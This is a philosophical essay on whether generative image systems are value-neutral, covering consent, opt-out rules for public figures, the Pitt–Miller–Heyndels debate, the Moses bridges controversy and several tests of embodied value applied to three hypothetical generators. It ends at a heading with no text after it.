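# Are generative AI systems neutral tools? Consent, refusal and the reproduction of people and their work

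## What does it mean to call a technology neutral?

Generative AI systems are computer programs that produce new text, images, sound or video on request. They can produce a person's likeness, which is a recognisable representation of that person's face, body or voice. They can also imitate an artist's style, which is the recognisable manner shared by the artist's works. Philosophers of technology disagree about whether such systems can themselves be morally criticised, or only the people who use them.

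Suppose an actor has told several interviewers that she wants no AI portraits of herself. A user asks an image generator for a portrait of her by name and gets one. According to the neutrality thesis, technological artefacts do not and cannot embody moral values, so the generator is no more open to criticism than a paintbrush. The instrumental view applies this thesis to responsibility. It holds that the generator was a means, and that if the portrait wrongs the actor, the user wronged her. Boaz Miller rejects the thesis in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), but illustrates it with a knife that can kill an innocent person or peel an orange for a starving one.

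Opponents of the thesis point out that before the user typed anything, somebody had built a system in which the actor's refusal either could or could not stop the picture. They hold that this feature of the design is open to moral judgement whether or not anyone uses it. The two sides can agree on every fact about how the program works, and even that the portrait wrongs the actor, but they disagree about whether moral judgement applies to the user's act alone or to the system as well. Most philosophers of technology side with the opponents, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, although Joseph Pitt has defended the thesis at length, on the ground that nobody can find a value by inspecting a physical object.

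### What happens to the request

Older machine-learning systems mostly assigned a label or a probability to an input. A generative model instead learns the structure of the examples it is trained on, called its training data, and can then produce new samples that resemble them, as Klenk (2025) explains in *The Ethics of Generative AI*. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, trained an earlier image generator on captioned pictures, some publicly available and some licensed, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes alongside a model. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) lists the data sources for the company's newer generator as the public internet, partner firms, users and OpenAI's own staff.

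Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples. If the training data held enough captioned pictures of the actor, the trained model can use the weights alone to draw a face that people recognise as hers, without retrieving any of the pictures. Engineers call the moment when a trained model answers a request "inference time".

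Most companies add guardrails to the model, which are rules or filters that block some requests or outputs. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, a language model first checks the request against company policy. A separate monitoring model examines the text and any uploaded pictures, and then the finished image before the user sees it. When OpenAI tested the system with prompts written to draw out images that violate its policy, 1.09% of the prompts to one version of the model resulted in the user seeing such an image. Because the test used OpenAI's own policy as the standard, the figure doesn't measure how often the system respects the wishes of the people it depicts.

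All of these checks run on computers that OpenAI controls, because ChatGPT is a hosted service. The user sends a request and receives a picture, but never gets a copy of the model. Other developers publish their models with open weights, which anyone may download, run and alter. Someone who runs such a model at home can leave out the developer's filters. If the developer later adds the actor's name to a block list, the copies that people have already downloaded will still draw her.

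### Refusal, silence and the default

A refusal is an expressed no to a use of one's likeness, style or work, and silence is the absence of any answer. The default is what the system does when the person is silent. An opt-out rule allows a use by default, unless the person objects, and an opt-in rule blocks it by default, unless the person agrees.

Engineers use "refusal" differently, to mean that a model declines to answer. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) count it among the techniques a chatbot can use to avoid taking political sides. This differs from a person's refusal, since a model may decline to draw someone who would have been delighted and still draw the actor who said no.

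OpenAI has applied several of these rules to much the same request. In its DALL·E series it tried to prevent all pictures of public figures, whatever the person wanted, so the rule was neither opt-in nor opt-out. In March 2025 it released a new generator inside ChatGPT that could depict adult public figures unless they opted out; Willison (2025) quotes the change in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*. *Creating with Sora safely* describes an opt-in rule for the company's video generator, with measures to block public figures except those who had joined a feature that lets people control, and later withdraw, the use of their own face and voice.

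One product can also combine opt-out and opt-in rules. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) invited public figures to fill in a form if they did not want to be depicted, but forbade users to edit pictures of any real person without that person's explicit consent. On paper, then, the actor had to opt out to prevent portraits made from her typed name, while altering her photograph required her consent in advance.

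Her case also brings out something that the bare definitions leave open. She has refused, in the ordinary sense, in front of several interviewers. If the company acts only on forms, the system will treat her as silent and apply the default. An opt-out rule therefore needs a further rule about which ways of saying no count. (What, if anything, makes it wrong to override her no is a question about the ethics of consent, and none of these definitions answers it.)

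### Four claims under one word

Gerald Gaus complained of political philosophers that most of them know whether they are for neutrality or against it, yet his *Liberal Neutrality* finds "considerable confusion about what 'it' is". The same is true of technology. Someone who calls an image generator neutral may mean any of the following:

1. The artefact carries no moral value of its own.
2. Its makers favoured no party.
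3. Its effects fall evenly on everyone.
4. Its makers bear no responsibility for what people do with it.

The neutrality thesis is only the claim that the artefact itself carries no value. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, gives it a strict form: necessarily, technological artefacts do not embody moral values. An embodied value here is one that the artefact is said to carry, as distinct from the values of its makers or users. Because of the word "necessarily", a single possible counterexample would refute the thesis, so opponents can grant that hammers and paintbrushes are value-free. Heyndels also describes a weaker position, on which artefacts do embody values but these always conflict and cancel out, though he doubts that anyone could calculate the balance.

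Whether a technology's makers meant to favour anyone is a separate question from whom its effects favour. Political philosophers made this distinction long ago in discussing the state. John Rawls distinguished neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect and thought the latter "undoubtedly impossible", as *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts, because institutions inevitably push society in some direction. The two claims also need different evidence. Fisher and colleagues point out that consequences are hard to evaluate because outcomes are uncertain, and intentions because nobody can fully discern what a decision-maker wanted.

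Miller describes a Hewlett-Packard camera that followed a white woman's face as she moved but not a black man's, as two users showed in a widely watched video in 2009. Nothing suggests that the company intended to favour white customers. Miller suspects a tacit judgement about whose needs mattered, and a reader who shares his suspicion will say that the makers did favour white customers, without noticing. That further claim needs evidence beyond the camera's behaviour.

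Conversely, a technology designed to favour some people over others may not end up doing so. Langdon Winner argued in 1980 that the planner Robert Moses had built low bridges over the Long Island parkways to keep buses, and the Black New Yorkers who relied on them, from reaching the beaches. Historians have since disputed the story. But even if Moses did intend this, bus manufacturers could have responded with lower buses, as Pitt imagines, and everyone could have reached the beaches.

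Responsibility is independent of the other claims. If a firm adapts an image generator to one actor's face and sells it to a man it knows is harassing her, a defender of the neutrality thesis can say that the software carries no value and still condemn the sale, because the firm could foresee the use. Miller acknowledges that the thesis allows this kind of reasoning about expected misuse, though he thinks it gives engineers a weaker reason to hold back than an evil built into the technology would. An artefact might also embody a bad value although no individual engineer deserves blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists freedom to act, knowledge and causal contribution as the usual conditions for holding an individual responsible, and notes that engineers in large organisations often fail to meet them.

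This helps to explain why each side accuses the other of making excuses. Pitt objects that people who attribute values to machines can blame the machine for their own choices. Miller answers that the charge "cuts both ways", since weapons dealers call their products neutral to escape blame for the results. Both complaints are about responsibility, and neither settles whether an artefact can carry a value.

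An opt-out form that is open to every public figure on the same terms shows how the four claims differ. The company may have favoured nobody in offering it, but the form will still affect an actor whose agent files such forms differently from a local politician who has never heard of it. Whether the company is to blame for that difference depends on what it could have foreseen and done. Whether the generator embodies a value depends on what embodying a value requires, and the philosophers disagree about that.

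*Corporate Loyalty* (2026) uses another definition, calling a technology neutral if it does not further its manufacturer's goals beyond the relationship that benefits both manufacturer and user. This helps detect a chatbot that plays down its maker's scandals, but it has little bearing on the portrait. A generator could pass this test by giving users exactly what they want, and the actor, who is neither user nor manufacturer, would still have the same complaint.

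### Who or what decides

A normative choice settles whose interests or claims count, whether or not the chooser sees it that way. Deciding what happens to people who have said nothing is a normative choice. Not every design decision is normative, since choosing a file format for the finished portrait, for example, usually settles nobody's claims.

*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that designers always have some choice over the data they use, how they process it and the outputs they produce, and concludes that no AI system is neutral. The premise is hard to deny, but it establishes only that people made choices. A defender of the neutrality thesis can accept this and still insist that the values belong to those people and not to the product. Much of the philosophical dispute is about whether such choices give the product itself values.

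A choice can be normative even when the person making it is trying to avoid judging. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, explained the 2025 opt-out list in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. The company did not want to be the arbiter of who was "important enough" for protection, so it let anyone its models could depict decide for themselves. Whether or not this was a good choice, it was normative under the definition, because it ranked an objector's claim above the user's wish, and the user's wish above whatever someone who did not opt out might have preferred.

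People often say that "the system decided" to allow or block a picture, and the phrase covers three different situations. In the simplest, the system carries out what people decided. For example, if an actor's name is on a block list, the program finds it and stops the request. When OpenAI paused Sora's depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. in October 2025 after complaints from his estate, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After 'Disrespectful' Videos* (2025), the software enforced a decision that people had made.

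Sometimes the system does decide, in the thin sense that no person fixed the result in advance. Suppose the user leaves out the actor's name and describes her instead by her best-known role, her hair and the scar on her chin. No employee has ruled on that description. A monitoring model has to classify it as a request for her portrait or for an invented character, and its output determines how the request is handled. This does not make the model a moral agent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against conflating the claims that technologies carry values, that they shape what people do, and that they are moral agents.

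Sometimes nobody considered the outcome. If the actor shares her name with a novelist who would welcome portraits, a crude block list also blocks portraits of the novelist, although no one at the company weighed the novelist's interests. Jang reports that an earlier model, without clear guidelines, refused requests to make a person in a picture look heavier or to make their eyes look "more Asian", and so unintentionally implied that these features were offensive. Failing to consider an outcome does not by itself excuse the makers. Heyndels holds that ignorance can be culpable, and that people who create new technologies for very large numbers of users have a heavy duty to find out what harm they might do.

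## Is the general argument for neutrality sound?

Joseph Pitt set out his main argument for the neutrality thesis in a 2014 essay called "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". It concerns artefacts in general, so if it succeeds, no image generator can embody a value, however its makers designed it. Miller reconstructs the argument in three steps:

1. An artefact embodies a value in a non-trivial sense only if people can empirically identify that value from the artefact.
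2. People cannot empirically identify values from artefacts.
3. Therefore artefacts embody no values, or embody them only in a trivial sense.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so a critic has to reject at least one of them.

Pitt does not directly defend the premise that embodied values must be identifiable (the "detection requirement"), but Miller finds two grounds for it in Pitt's essay. One is pragmatism, the view that a distinction is meaningless unless drawing it makes some tangible difference to people's lives. The other is Pitt's definition of a value as a person's or group's endorsement of a state of affairs they prefer, an endorsement that motivates them to act. Someone who values road safety, for example, endorses a world with fewer crashes and acts accordingly. This definition supports the requirement because a value that nobody could recognise could hardly motivate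 anybody.

Pitt argues that nobody can find values in artefacts. He asks his readers to imagine the plans for one of Robert Moses's low overpasses and to point to the value. The arrow marking the clearance shows only a distance, and Pitt sees no principled way to count that number as a human value and the plans' other numbers, such as the depth of the roadbed, as measurements. When he looks at the finished bridge, he sees bricks, stones and pavement, and asks of the values, "How much do they weigh?" He could ask the same question about an image generator, because an engineer who opened its file of weights would find a very long list of numbers, none of them recognisable as disregard for an actor's wishes.

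Pitt also asks whose values an artefact would embody. His example is the football stadium at Virginia Tech, his university, which some people say embodies values. The university's president may see it as a symbol of prestige, the players as a step towards a professional career, and the students as a symbol of everything good about the university. Pitt sees no reason to say that the stadium itself embodies one of these rather than another.

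The words "or only in a trivial sense" depend on a separate argument, which Pitt takes from the philosopher of science Richard Rudner. In Miller's illustration, engineers must decide whether a cheaper way of casting concrete ceilings is safe. Tests never give them certainty, so they must decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad they think a collapse would be compared with wasting money. Pitt holds that all human decisions involve values in this way. If the ceiling embodies values only because people made decisions about it, then calling it value-laden adds nothing to saying that people made those decisions.

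### Must an embodied value be detectable?

Miller objects that the detection requirement confuses whether a value is present with whether anyone can detect it. He also thinks that Pitt's definition begs the question. Bridges do not endorse anything, so if values are endorsements, no evidence about any bridge could count against the neutrality thesis. Miller prefers to define a value as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, which leaves open whether an object can carry one. He adds that people can value things without being motivated to act, as when someone appreciates the beauty of mathematics but has no wish to do any.

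Miller then offers two counterexamples. A blind woman who loves archery may collect memorabilia of great archers yet be unable to recognise a good archer, even though the archer has the excellence she values. City benches with high bars between the seats stop homeless people from lying down, but most passers-by see only a bench. He thinks values in technology are effective partly because people often fail to notice them.

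Heyndels also rejects the neutrality thesis, but he thinks that none of this refutes the detection requirement. If the definition begs the question, it wrongly guarantees the other premise, that nobody will find a value in a bridge. The archery enthusiast may not be able to see a good archer, but she could recognise one from the way the archer talks about the sport or from the steadiness of her draw. Even if the enthusiast couldn't, other people could. Heyndels compares her to someone who cannot program and so cannot tell from Twitter's code whether the platform boosts its owner's posts, although a programmer could. The purpose of the bars on the bench is easy to miss, but anyone who wonders why they are there can work it out. A counterexample would have to be an embodied value that nobody could identify, and Miller does not supply one.

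Heyndels is right about the examples, but he asks for something almost impossible to provide, because in any actual case convincing enough to cite, somebody would already have identified the value. Miller's distinction between presence and detection still holds, because Pitt has given no reason to believe that an artefact's values must be discoverable. Heyndels does not give one either, and says explicitly that he is not defending the requirement. He notes that Pitt never explains who must be able to identify the values. This matters for a hosted image generator, because an employee can look for the actor's name in the block list, while everyone else has to infer the rule from the images the generator produces.

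### Can anyone find a value in an artefact?

Miller thinks people sometimes can. The designers of a computer-game environment for teaching girls to program wrote in their design documents that autonomy and gender equity were guiding values. Miller says the documents are evidence of the game's values, but the game itself embodies them. A road sign reading "danger" embodies safety partly through its wording, but also through its shape and how it reflects headlights. If it flashed so much that it distracted drivers, it would no longer embody safety.

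Miller's reply about the stadium relies on John Searle's account of social facts. A piece of paper is a five-dollar bill only because people share the belief that it is, but this is still an objective fact that one dissenter cannot change. Miller argues that a cross in a church likewise embodies religious values even if some visitors give it a private meaning. Physical features also limit the plausible interpretations. A university that did not care about football would not have built a large stadium, and a dozen dingy bleachers could not symbolise prestige.

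A defender of neutrality might object that all this involves interpretation, whereas Pitt asked for observation. Miller answers that scientific observation involves interpretation too. Without a theory, J. J. Thomson's discovery of the electron would have been little more than a report of water drops behaving oddly near charged plates.

Heyndels agrees with Miller about what road signs need in order to work, but doesn't think this refutes Pitt. A defender of neutrality can accept that a warning requires suitable materials and still maintain that the metal and paint don't contain the value of safety, because drivers supply the meaning. Similarly, the stadium's size may show what the university valued without showing that the concrete has any values.

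Heyndels's own criticism begins with the way Pitt describes artefacts. If a bridge is only a physical object, a complete description of it lists properties such as its mass, shape and position. That list contains no values, but it also leaves out the bridge's function. Similarly, a hammer is defective if it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and physics has no term for that purpose. Heyndels therefore holds that nobody can describe an artefact as an artefact without mentioning its function and the intentions behind it. He builds on Peter Kroes and Anthonie Meijers, who say that technical artefacts have a dual nature, as physical structures and as things with functions that refer to human purposes.

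This suggests an answer to Pitt's question about the plans. The clearance and the roadbed depth are both just distances if we ignore what they are for, but they may serve very different purposes.

The rest of Heyndels's argument goes from functions to values. He distinguishes several kinds of function, including unintended ones. Historians and social scientists can establish by ordinary research what people made an artefact to do and what it actually does. Intentions can deserve moral approval or disapproval, so he concludes that someone who can identify an artefact's function can also identify its value.

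This last step is the most open to objection. Suppose a historian finds a letter in which a planner explains that he wants low bridges to keep poor people off a beach. Pitt could accept the letter as genuine and reply that the historian has learned something about the planner rather than the bridges. Heyndels writes that embodied values derive from human intentional action, or from a culpable lack of awareness. The bridges could still embody those values, just as a banknote really is worth five dollars although its worth derives from what people believe. But Pitt can reject this comparison without contradicting anything in the notion of a function.

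Even so, Heyndels seriously weakens the argument. Pitt's challenge to find the value among the bricks is a poor test, because functions would fail it too, and hardly anyone denies that hammers have functions. Without that test, Pitt loses his main reason for saying that values cannot be found in artefacts. He can still deny that they are there, but he needs a different argument.

Miller answers the charge of triviality by arguing that values built into artefacts last in a way that ordinary decisions often do not. The New York subway's builders could have made it accessible to disabled people at the outset. To do so now, the city would have to dig up much of it and move water, electricity and communications lines. Software can be just as hard to change. In 2016 the United States still controlled its nuclear arsenal with computers from the 1970s that used eight-inch floppy disks. Organisations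 hesitate to replace such systems because the people who knew why the code was written that way have usually left.

Durability gives people a practical reason to care about values in artefacts, but durability is a matter of degree. Laws and customs can also outlive the people who made them, and some software is easy to change. Miller's reply therefore has more force for open-weights models, which a developer cannot recall, than for a hosted generator's block list.

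### The bridges on Long Island

Winner's story that Moses built low bridges to keep Black New Yorkers from the beaches has become the standard example in this debate. Winner took it from *The Power Broker*, Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses.

In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, Joerges (1999) traced Caro's account to two interviews. Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, told Caro that Moses had instructed him to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, said he noticed the low bridges while driving along a parkway decades later. He measured one and found a clearance of eleven feet at the kerb, where he would have expected fourteen. Joerges could find no earlier source for the alleged intention.

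He also gave reasons to doubt it. Parkways across the United States were closed to trucks, buses and other commercial vehicles, apparently with one exception, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon. So buses could not have used Moses's parkways even if he had built the bridges higher. Black New Yorkers could reach the beaches by other routes, and American civil engineers told Joerges that raising the bridges would have been very expensive. Joerges was not trying to clear Moses, whom he calls a structural racist and an "undemocratic scoundrel". He also mentions that Moses vetoed a railway branch line to Jones Beach, which Caro took as further evidence of prejudice.

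In Bunk's *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*, Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell University, writes that he too had long doubted the story, although he was sure Moses was a bigot. In 2017 he compared the 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 structures on other parkways of the period. Moses's were substantially lower, and Campanella concluded that Shapiro had apparently told the truth. History News Network's *Fact Check*, which reports his measurements, also quotes the Columbia University historian Kenneth Jackson, who insists that Caro is wrong. Jackson says the landscape architect in charge of designing the bridges attributed their height to cost.

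Campanella's figures count against Joerges's claim that Moses did nothing different from other parks commissioners. They do not settle why his bridges were lower, since he could also have built them that way to save money. The general ban on buses is weaker evidence of Moses's innocence than it looks, because a later commissioner could have lifted a ban far more easily than he could have raised the bridges. Koppelman understood the bridges as a guarantee that buses would never use the parkways. The evidence is mixed, so a philosopher who needs a proven case of racist design should choose another. The bridges' physical effect is not in doubt, however. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* mentions a bus full of high-school students that hit an overpass on the Southern State Parkway.

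Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper replied to Joerges that the story about Moses was a kind of urban legend, whose truth nobody could finally settle. In his answer, *Scams Cannot be Busted*, Joerges (1999) wrote that Moses's intentions played no significant role in his argument. He doubted what Winner said about any technical artefact, and proposed to look for the power of things in the words of the people who speak for them, rather than in the things' material form.

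### Why a possible case would be enough

The strong version of the neutrality thesis says that artefacts cannot embody moral values, so Heyndels thinks its opponents do not need the story about Moses to be true. They can imagine a planner who built his bridges low to keep Black families off a beach, and succeeded. If those bridges would embody a racist value, the strong thesis is false.

Pitt's argument does not depend on whether Caro's account is true. He would ask the same question about the plans if every detail were correct, and he would say even of an imaginary bridge that the racism belonged to the planner. Whatever history his opponents cite, they still have to explain why the value belongs to the bridge as well as to the planner.

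Someone who gives up the strong thesis may still hold a weaker one, such as that an artefact could embody a value but no existing artefact does. An imaginary planner cannot refute this claim, so opponents need real cases, and some have histories that are much better established than that of the parkway bridges. Miller discusses Eric Katz's study of the Nazi death camps, whose furnaces had extra chambers to burn bodies faster and did not keep the ashes of different people apart. These features show the engineers' purpose. Katz's example also challenges another weak thesis, that embodied values always cancel each other out, since it is hard to say what good value in the furnaces could balance the evil one.

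Another fallback is to defend a type of technology as neutral while conceding that some examples of it are not. Winner himself distinguished values that belong to a whole type of artefact from values that belong only to particular examples. Overpasses in general may be neutral even if Moses's were not. Similarly, someone could hold that image generation is a neutral technique but that one company's generator, with its particular training data and filters, is not neutral.

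The argument also depends on what "technology" includes. Heyndels points out that neutrality is much harder to defend when the word covers the organisations and people around an artefact as well as the artefact itself. But the critic's conclusion is then less interesting, because nobody doubted that people have values. A hosted image service includes a model, several filters, a written policy and the staff who enforce it. Critics who say that "the system" disregards the actor's refusal should say which of these they mean, since Pitt would agree that the staff can disregard it.

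### What follows for a particular generator

The neutrality thesis may still be true even if Pitt's argument for it fails. And if the strong thesis is false, it follows only that some possible artefact embodies some value. The death-camp furnaces could embody evil, for example, even if the program that drew the actor and every other image generator were as neutral as Pitt believes.

A critic of a particular generator therefore has to argue from facts about that generator. Two companies' products might both draw the actor after she has refused, one because a programming error lets her name through a filter built to honour refusals, and the other because the company never considered that anyone might refuse. The portraits may be indistinguishable, and the actor may have the same complaint about both. The failure of Pitt's argument does not settle whether the two generators embody the same value,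 or any value at all.

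## When does a generative system embody a value?

Philosophers who reject the neutrality thesis still have to say what makes an artefact embody a value, and they have proposed rival tests. The tests largely agree about sea dikes but not about image generators, as three cases show:

- Case A: A company trains a general image model and gives it no way of handling refusals. It draws the actor who wants no AI portraits for anyone who types her name.
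- Case B: The company adds a refusal list to the same model. The list holds the names of people who have said that they do not want to appear in pictures, and the program stops any request that contains one of them.
- Case C: Another company sells an app that turns an ordinary photograph of any real person into a sexual image. The person in the photograph has no part in the process.

The disputed value in A and C is a bad one, disregard for the wishes of the people depicted, while in B it is respect for their refusals.

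### Must the designers have intended it?

Ibo van de Poel, who developed his test with Peter Kroes and later extended it to AI, distinguishes three kinds of value. Intended values are those designers try to build into a product, and realised values are those its actual use brings about. An embodied value is one that the designers intended and that proper use of the product realises. The two conditions must also be connected, so that the product serves the value because its designers made it for that purpose.

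Miller quotes the standard example of sea dikes, which embody safety because engineers build them to protect people from floods and they do. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing, because its designers did not make it for that purpose. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody patients' wellbeing, because its makers intended it to improve patients' lives and it doesn't. Van de Poel thinks that realised values are not enough either. A fatal crash may result from freak circumstances or misuse, so it does not by itself show that a self-driving car is unsafe.

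The generator whose faulty filter lets the actor's name through is like the pacemaker. Its makers intended it to respect refusals, but it does not embody that value. Makers who never considered refusals did not even intend their generator to respect them.

On this test, A, like the bread knife, does not embody disregard, because the company wanted a model that could draw people and did not design it to override anyone's refusal. B embodies respect if the company built the list to respect refusals and the list works. C embodies disregard, because its makers designed it to sexualise people who have no say, and it does so when used properly.

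The seller of C might answer that the app is meant for couples who have both agreed. Van de Poel treats an artefact as a physical structure together with a use plan, which describes how to use it to achieve certain goals. Two products with the same structure can therefore embody different values, and C could run on the same weights that the company trained for A. Whether the seller's answer holds depends on C's actual use plan. An advertisement inviting customers to undress their classmates is better evidence of that plan than a line in the terms of service.

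Users can also change a use plan. Van de Poel counts it as a form of redesign when users work out a new use and pass it on to others. If people on a forum share instructions for making sexual images of celebrities with the model in A, the model together with those instructions may come to embody disregard, even though the company has changed nothing.

The hardest case for van de Poel is harm that occurs regularly without anyone intending it. His example is a recommender system built to serve customers but which keeps enclosing them in filter bubbles. His test implies that the system embodies no bad value, and he admits that this may seem mistaken. But if he dropped the condition about intentions, the bread knife would embody killing. He says instead that once such harm is systematic, the designers are obliged to design against it, and that until they do, the system fails to embody a good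 value. After enough complaints, the company in A would have this obligation. However, a paintbrush also fails to embody respect for refusals, so accepting this verdict about A means conceding a good deal to the neutrality thesis.

Van de Poel also applies the test to whole AI systems, which include people, institutional rules and coded rules as well as software. Such a system embodies a value if it serves that value because of the components that people designed for it. B can therefore embody respect even though it uses the same central model as A.

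Michael Klenk raised two objections to the original version of this test in 2021. One is that intentions are hard to discover. A designer may have chosen wood because it was cheap, local or pleasant to touch, and the finished object does not reveal which. Design documents help, but a second manufacturer can copy the product exactly with different aims, and under the test the two identical objects then embody different values. This is awkward in B. If one company keeps a refusal list out of respect and another keeps the same list only to avoid lawsuits, only the first list embodies respect under the test, although both protect the actor equally well.

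The other objection is that the test fixes an artefact's values at the design stage, but people often adopt artefacts for new purposes, such as playing recorded sermons on portable cassette players. Van de Poel's idea that new use plans amount to redesign partly answers this objection. The objection about hidden intentions is more serious for image generators, because outsiders seldom see a company's design documents.

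### Does an innocent justification clear a system?

Miller offers a test that does not require anyone to find out what the designers were thinking. According to his Values-Principle, an artefact may be said to embody a value if three conditions hold:

1. A certain function is value-laden.
2. The artefact needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively.
3. Nothing else reasonably justifies the presence of those features.

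Miller illustrates it with reports from 2018 that Apple's iPhone XS automatically made selfies more attractive, for example by blurring wrinkles. Apple did not disclose how the phone did this. But Miller says that if some part of the phone's chip had no use except to improve selfies, that chip would embody social and aesthetic values.

C very probably meets all three conditions. The app needs a component that keeps a face recognisable while generating a naked body for it, and it is hard to think of another good reason to include that component in a product that accepts a photograph of anybody.

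The refusal list in B probably meets them as well. Stopping pictures of people who object is a value-laden function, and the program needs some record of who they are to do it. A company might keep the list only because it fears lawsuits, but that motive doesn't give the list a different function. So Miller's principle, read this way, gives the same result whether a company keeps the list out of respect or fear, while van de Poel's test distinguishes the two cases.

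A does not meet the third condition. The weights that let the model draw the actor also let it draw people who have agreed to be drawn, historical figures and crowds of strangers, and these uses are reason enough to have the weights. A may still not be neutral, because Miller states in a note that his principle gives a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. He says it does not cover the Hewlett-Packard camera that failed to follow a black man's face, or early colour film. The film could reproduce many shades of pale skin but made darker skin look monotonous, and laboratories calibrated their colours with a card showing a white woman.

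The complaint about A, like those about the camera and the film, is about something missing. People object that the company provided no way to say no, not that A can draw faces. The Values-Principle, however, concerns what could justify the features an artefact has. Miller suspects a tacit judgement behind such omissions, but he gives no comparable principle for deciding when an omission makes the artefact itself value-laden.

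### Do unintended effects count?

Heyndels thinks they can. He distinguishes two kinds of function that an artefact can have. An aetiological function explains why the artefact exists, as turning lights on and off explains why there are light switches. A system function is a contribution to some larger whole, as a battery contributes to a car's ability to carry people. Either kind may be intended or unintended. For example, a totem pole may survive because it strengthens a tribe's sense of identity, even though no member of the tribe intended or has noticed this.

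For intended functions, Heyndels considers both the original purpose and later use. An artefact embodies a moral value if its original purpose is good or bad and most of its intended uses deserve the same judgement. If most later uses deserve the opposite judgement, the value can change. This answers Klenk's objection about new purposes, since the designer's aim does not fix the artefact's value permanently.

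Heyndels also counts harmful system functions that nobody intended. His examples, which contribute to social inequality, include facial recognition that fails to recognise darker-skinned women and cars designed for men that harm women. He says these technologies go against fairness even if their makers meant well.

C fails on both its purpose and its ordinary use. B does well on both, provided people use the list to keep themselves out of pictures and not, say, to block a rival who shares their name. A's original purpose is to make pictures, and if most of them don't show anyone who has refused, its intended functions give no reason to condemn it.

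That leaves A's unintended effects. To show that A has a harmful system function, researchers would have to find out how often the model overrides refusals, whom this affects, and whether users would have made the same pictures by other means. If most of the people affected were women, A would closely resemble his examples. If the overridden refusals were spread evenly across society, a critic would also have to argue that overriding them is the same kind of harm.

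Heyndels acknowledges that the notion of a system function is extremely inclusive. A water bottle on someone's desk contributes to that person's health, but also to their employer and the global economy. He restricts his attention to harmful contributions, but that still includes the bottle, since it contributes to whatever harm the employer does. He sets no threshold for how large or direct a contribution must be, and without one a critic could show that almost any artefact embodies something bad.

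### What does the system make easy?

Klenk's own test uses affordances, which are actions that an artefact makes possible or easy for a given kind of user. A chair affords sitting, and it affords lifting to people who are strong enough but not to a small child. On his 2021 account, an artefact embodies a value if and only if it affords some group of people an ability under certain conditions, and there is reason to respond to that ability positively or negatively. An assault rifle gives people the ability to kill easily, which there is reason to oppose, so it embodies a negative value.

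An object's affordances do not depend on its designers' intentions or on whether anyone uses it. A rifle on an uninhabited planet still affords shooting, because anyone who arrived and tried to fire it could.

The obvious difficulty is that nearly everything affords some harm. Klenk mentions a comic film in which a murderer spends years killing his victim with a spoon. He replies that affordances have to be specific and that people should judge them by normal circumstances. To compare the spoon with the rifle, he would ask how many people gain the ability to kill, how likely they are to succeed if they try, and how normal the circumstances are in which they succeed. Tollon (2022), in *Artifacts and affordances*, finds Klenk's account insufficient and proposes understanding affordances by whether they are meaningful and grading them by their force.

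Grading of this sort shows a difference between A and a paintbrush that the other tests tend to miss. Anyone who can type the actor's name can make a recognisable portrait of her with A, whereas making one with a brush requires being able to paint. It does not matter that most users never try, because the test concerns what happens when they do. Klenk differs most clearly here from Heyndels, who thinks it matters what most uses are like.

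B gives an ability to a different group, the people who might be depicted. The actor can now stop portraits of herself, and if there is reason to welcome that ability, B embodies a positive value. That value is limited, because users can still describe her without naming her, and if the company publishes the model with open weights, they can run it without the list.

Whether A embodies a negative value depends on the second half of the test, which requires a reason to oppose the ability to depict people who have refused. Facts about the model cannot settle whether there is such a reason. The ability lets a harasser make pictures of his former girlfriend, but it also lets a cartoonist depict a minister who does not want to appear in cartoons. A also makes many plainly good things possible, such as illustrating a story without being able to draw, so on this account it may embody both good and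 bad values.

Klenk has not given a verdict on systems like A. His later work on generative AI focuses on a different affordance: such systems invite people to experience their outputs as if a human had produced them. He treats the value of this affordance as a further question. He observes that imitation can sharpen complaints about training data, because people can see the connection between an output and the workers whose material went into the model.

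### Where the tests disagree

The table gives each test's verdict. For A and C, "yes" means the system embodies disregard for the people depicted, and for B, "yes" means it embodies respect for their refusals.

| Test | A: no handling of refusal | B: refusal list | C: app for sexual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention and proper use | No. The company did not design the model to override refusals. | Yes, if the company built the list out of respect and it works. | Yes. Proper use does what the makers intended. |
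| Values-Principle | No verdict. The model's features have innocent justifications, but failing a sufficient condition settles nothing. | Probably yes. The list has no other evident function. | Very probably yes. The key component has no other reasonable justification in such a product. |
| Intended and unintended functions | Undecided. Most uses may be harmless, so the verdict depends on evidence of wider harm. | Yes, if most people use the list for its purpose. | Yes. The purpose and the ordinary use are both bad. |
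| Affordances | Yes, if there is reason to oppose the ability to depict people who have refused. | Yes, to the extent that people can really keep themselves out of pictures. | Yes, and strongly, because the app makes a serious harm easy for almost anyone. |

A is therefore the disputed case. The four tests agree about C, and they agree about B except when the company's motives are selfish. If any one of the four tests is correct, C is enough to refute the strong neutrality thesis. Pitt would reject all four and say that the app's makers and customers have the bad values. But showing that C embodies a value does not show that A does, and most complaints about general-purpose image generators concern systems more like A.

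The disagreement about A is partly verbal. Van de Poel can say that the company wrongly neglected its obligation to redesign the model, and Heyndels can say that the company was to blame for its ignorance, so neither has to excuse it. They disagree about whether the company's failure gives the model itself a bad value. Klenk's test has two advantages here: it identifies a relevant difference between A and a paintbrush, and outsiders can apply it by using the model. Its drawback is that the result depends almost entirely on whether it is wrong to depict someone who has refused, which is primarily a question about people.

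### Is "embedding" the wrong picture?

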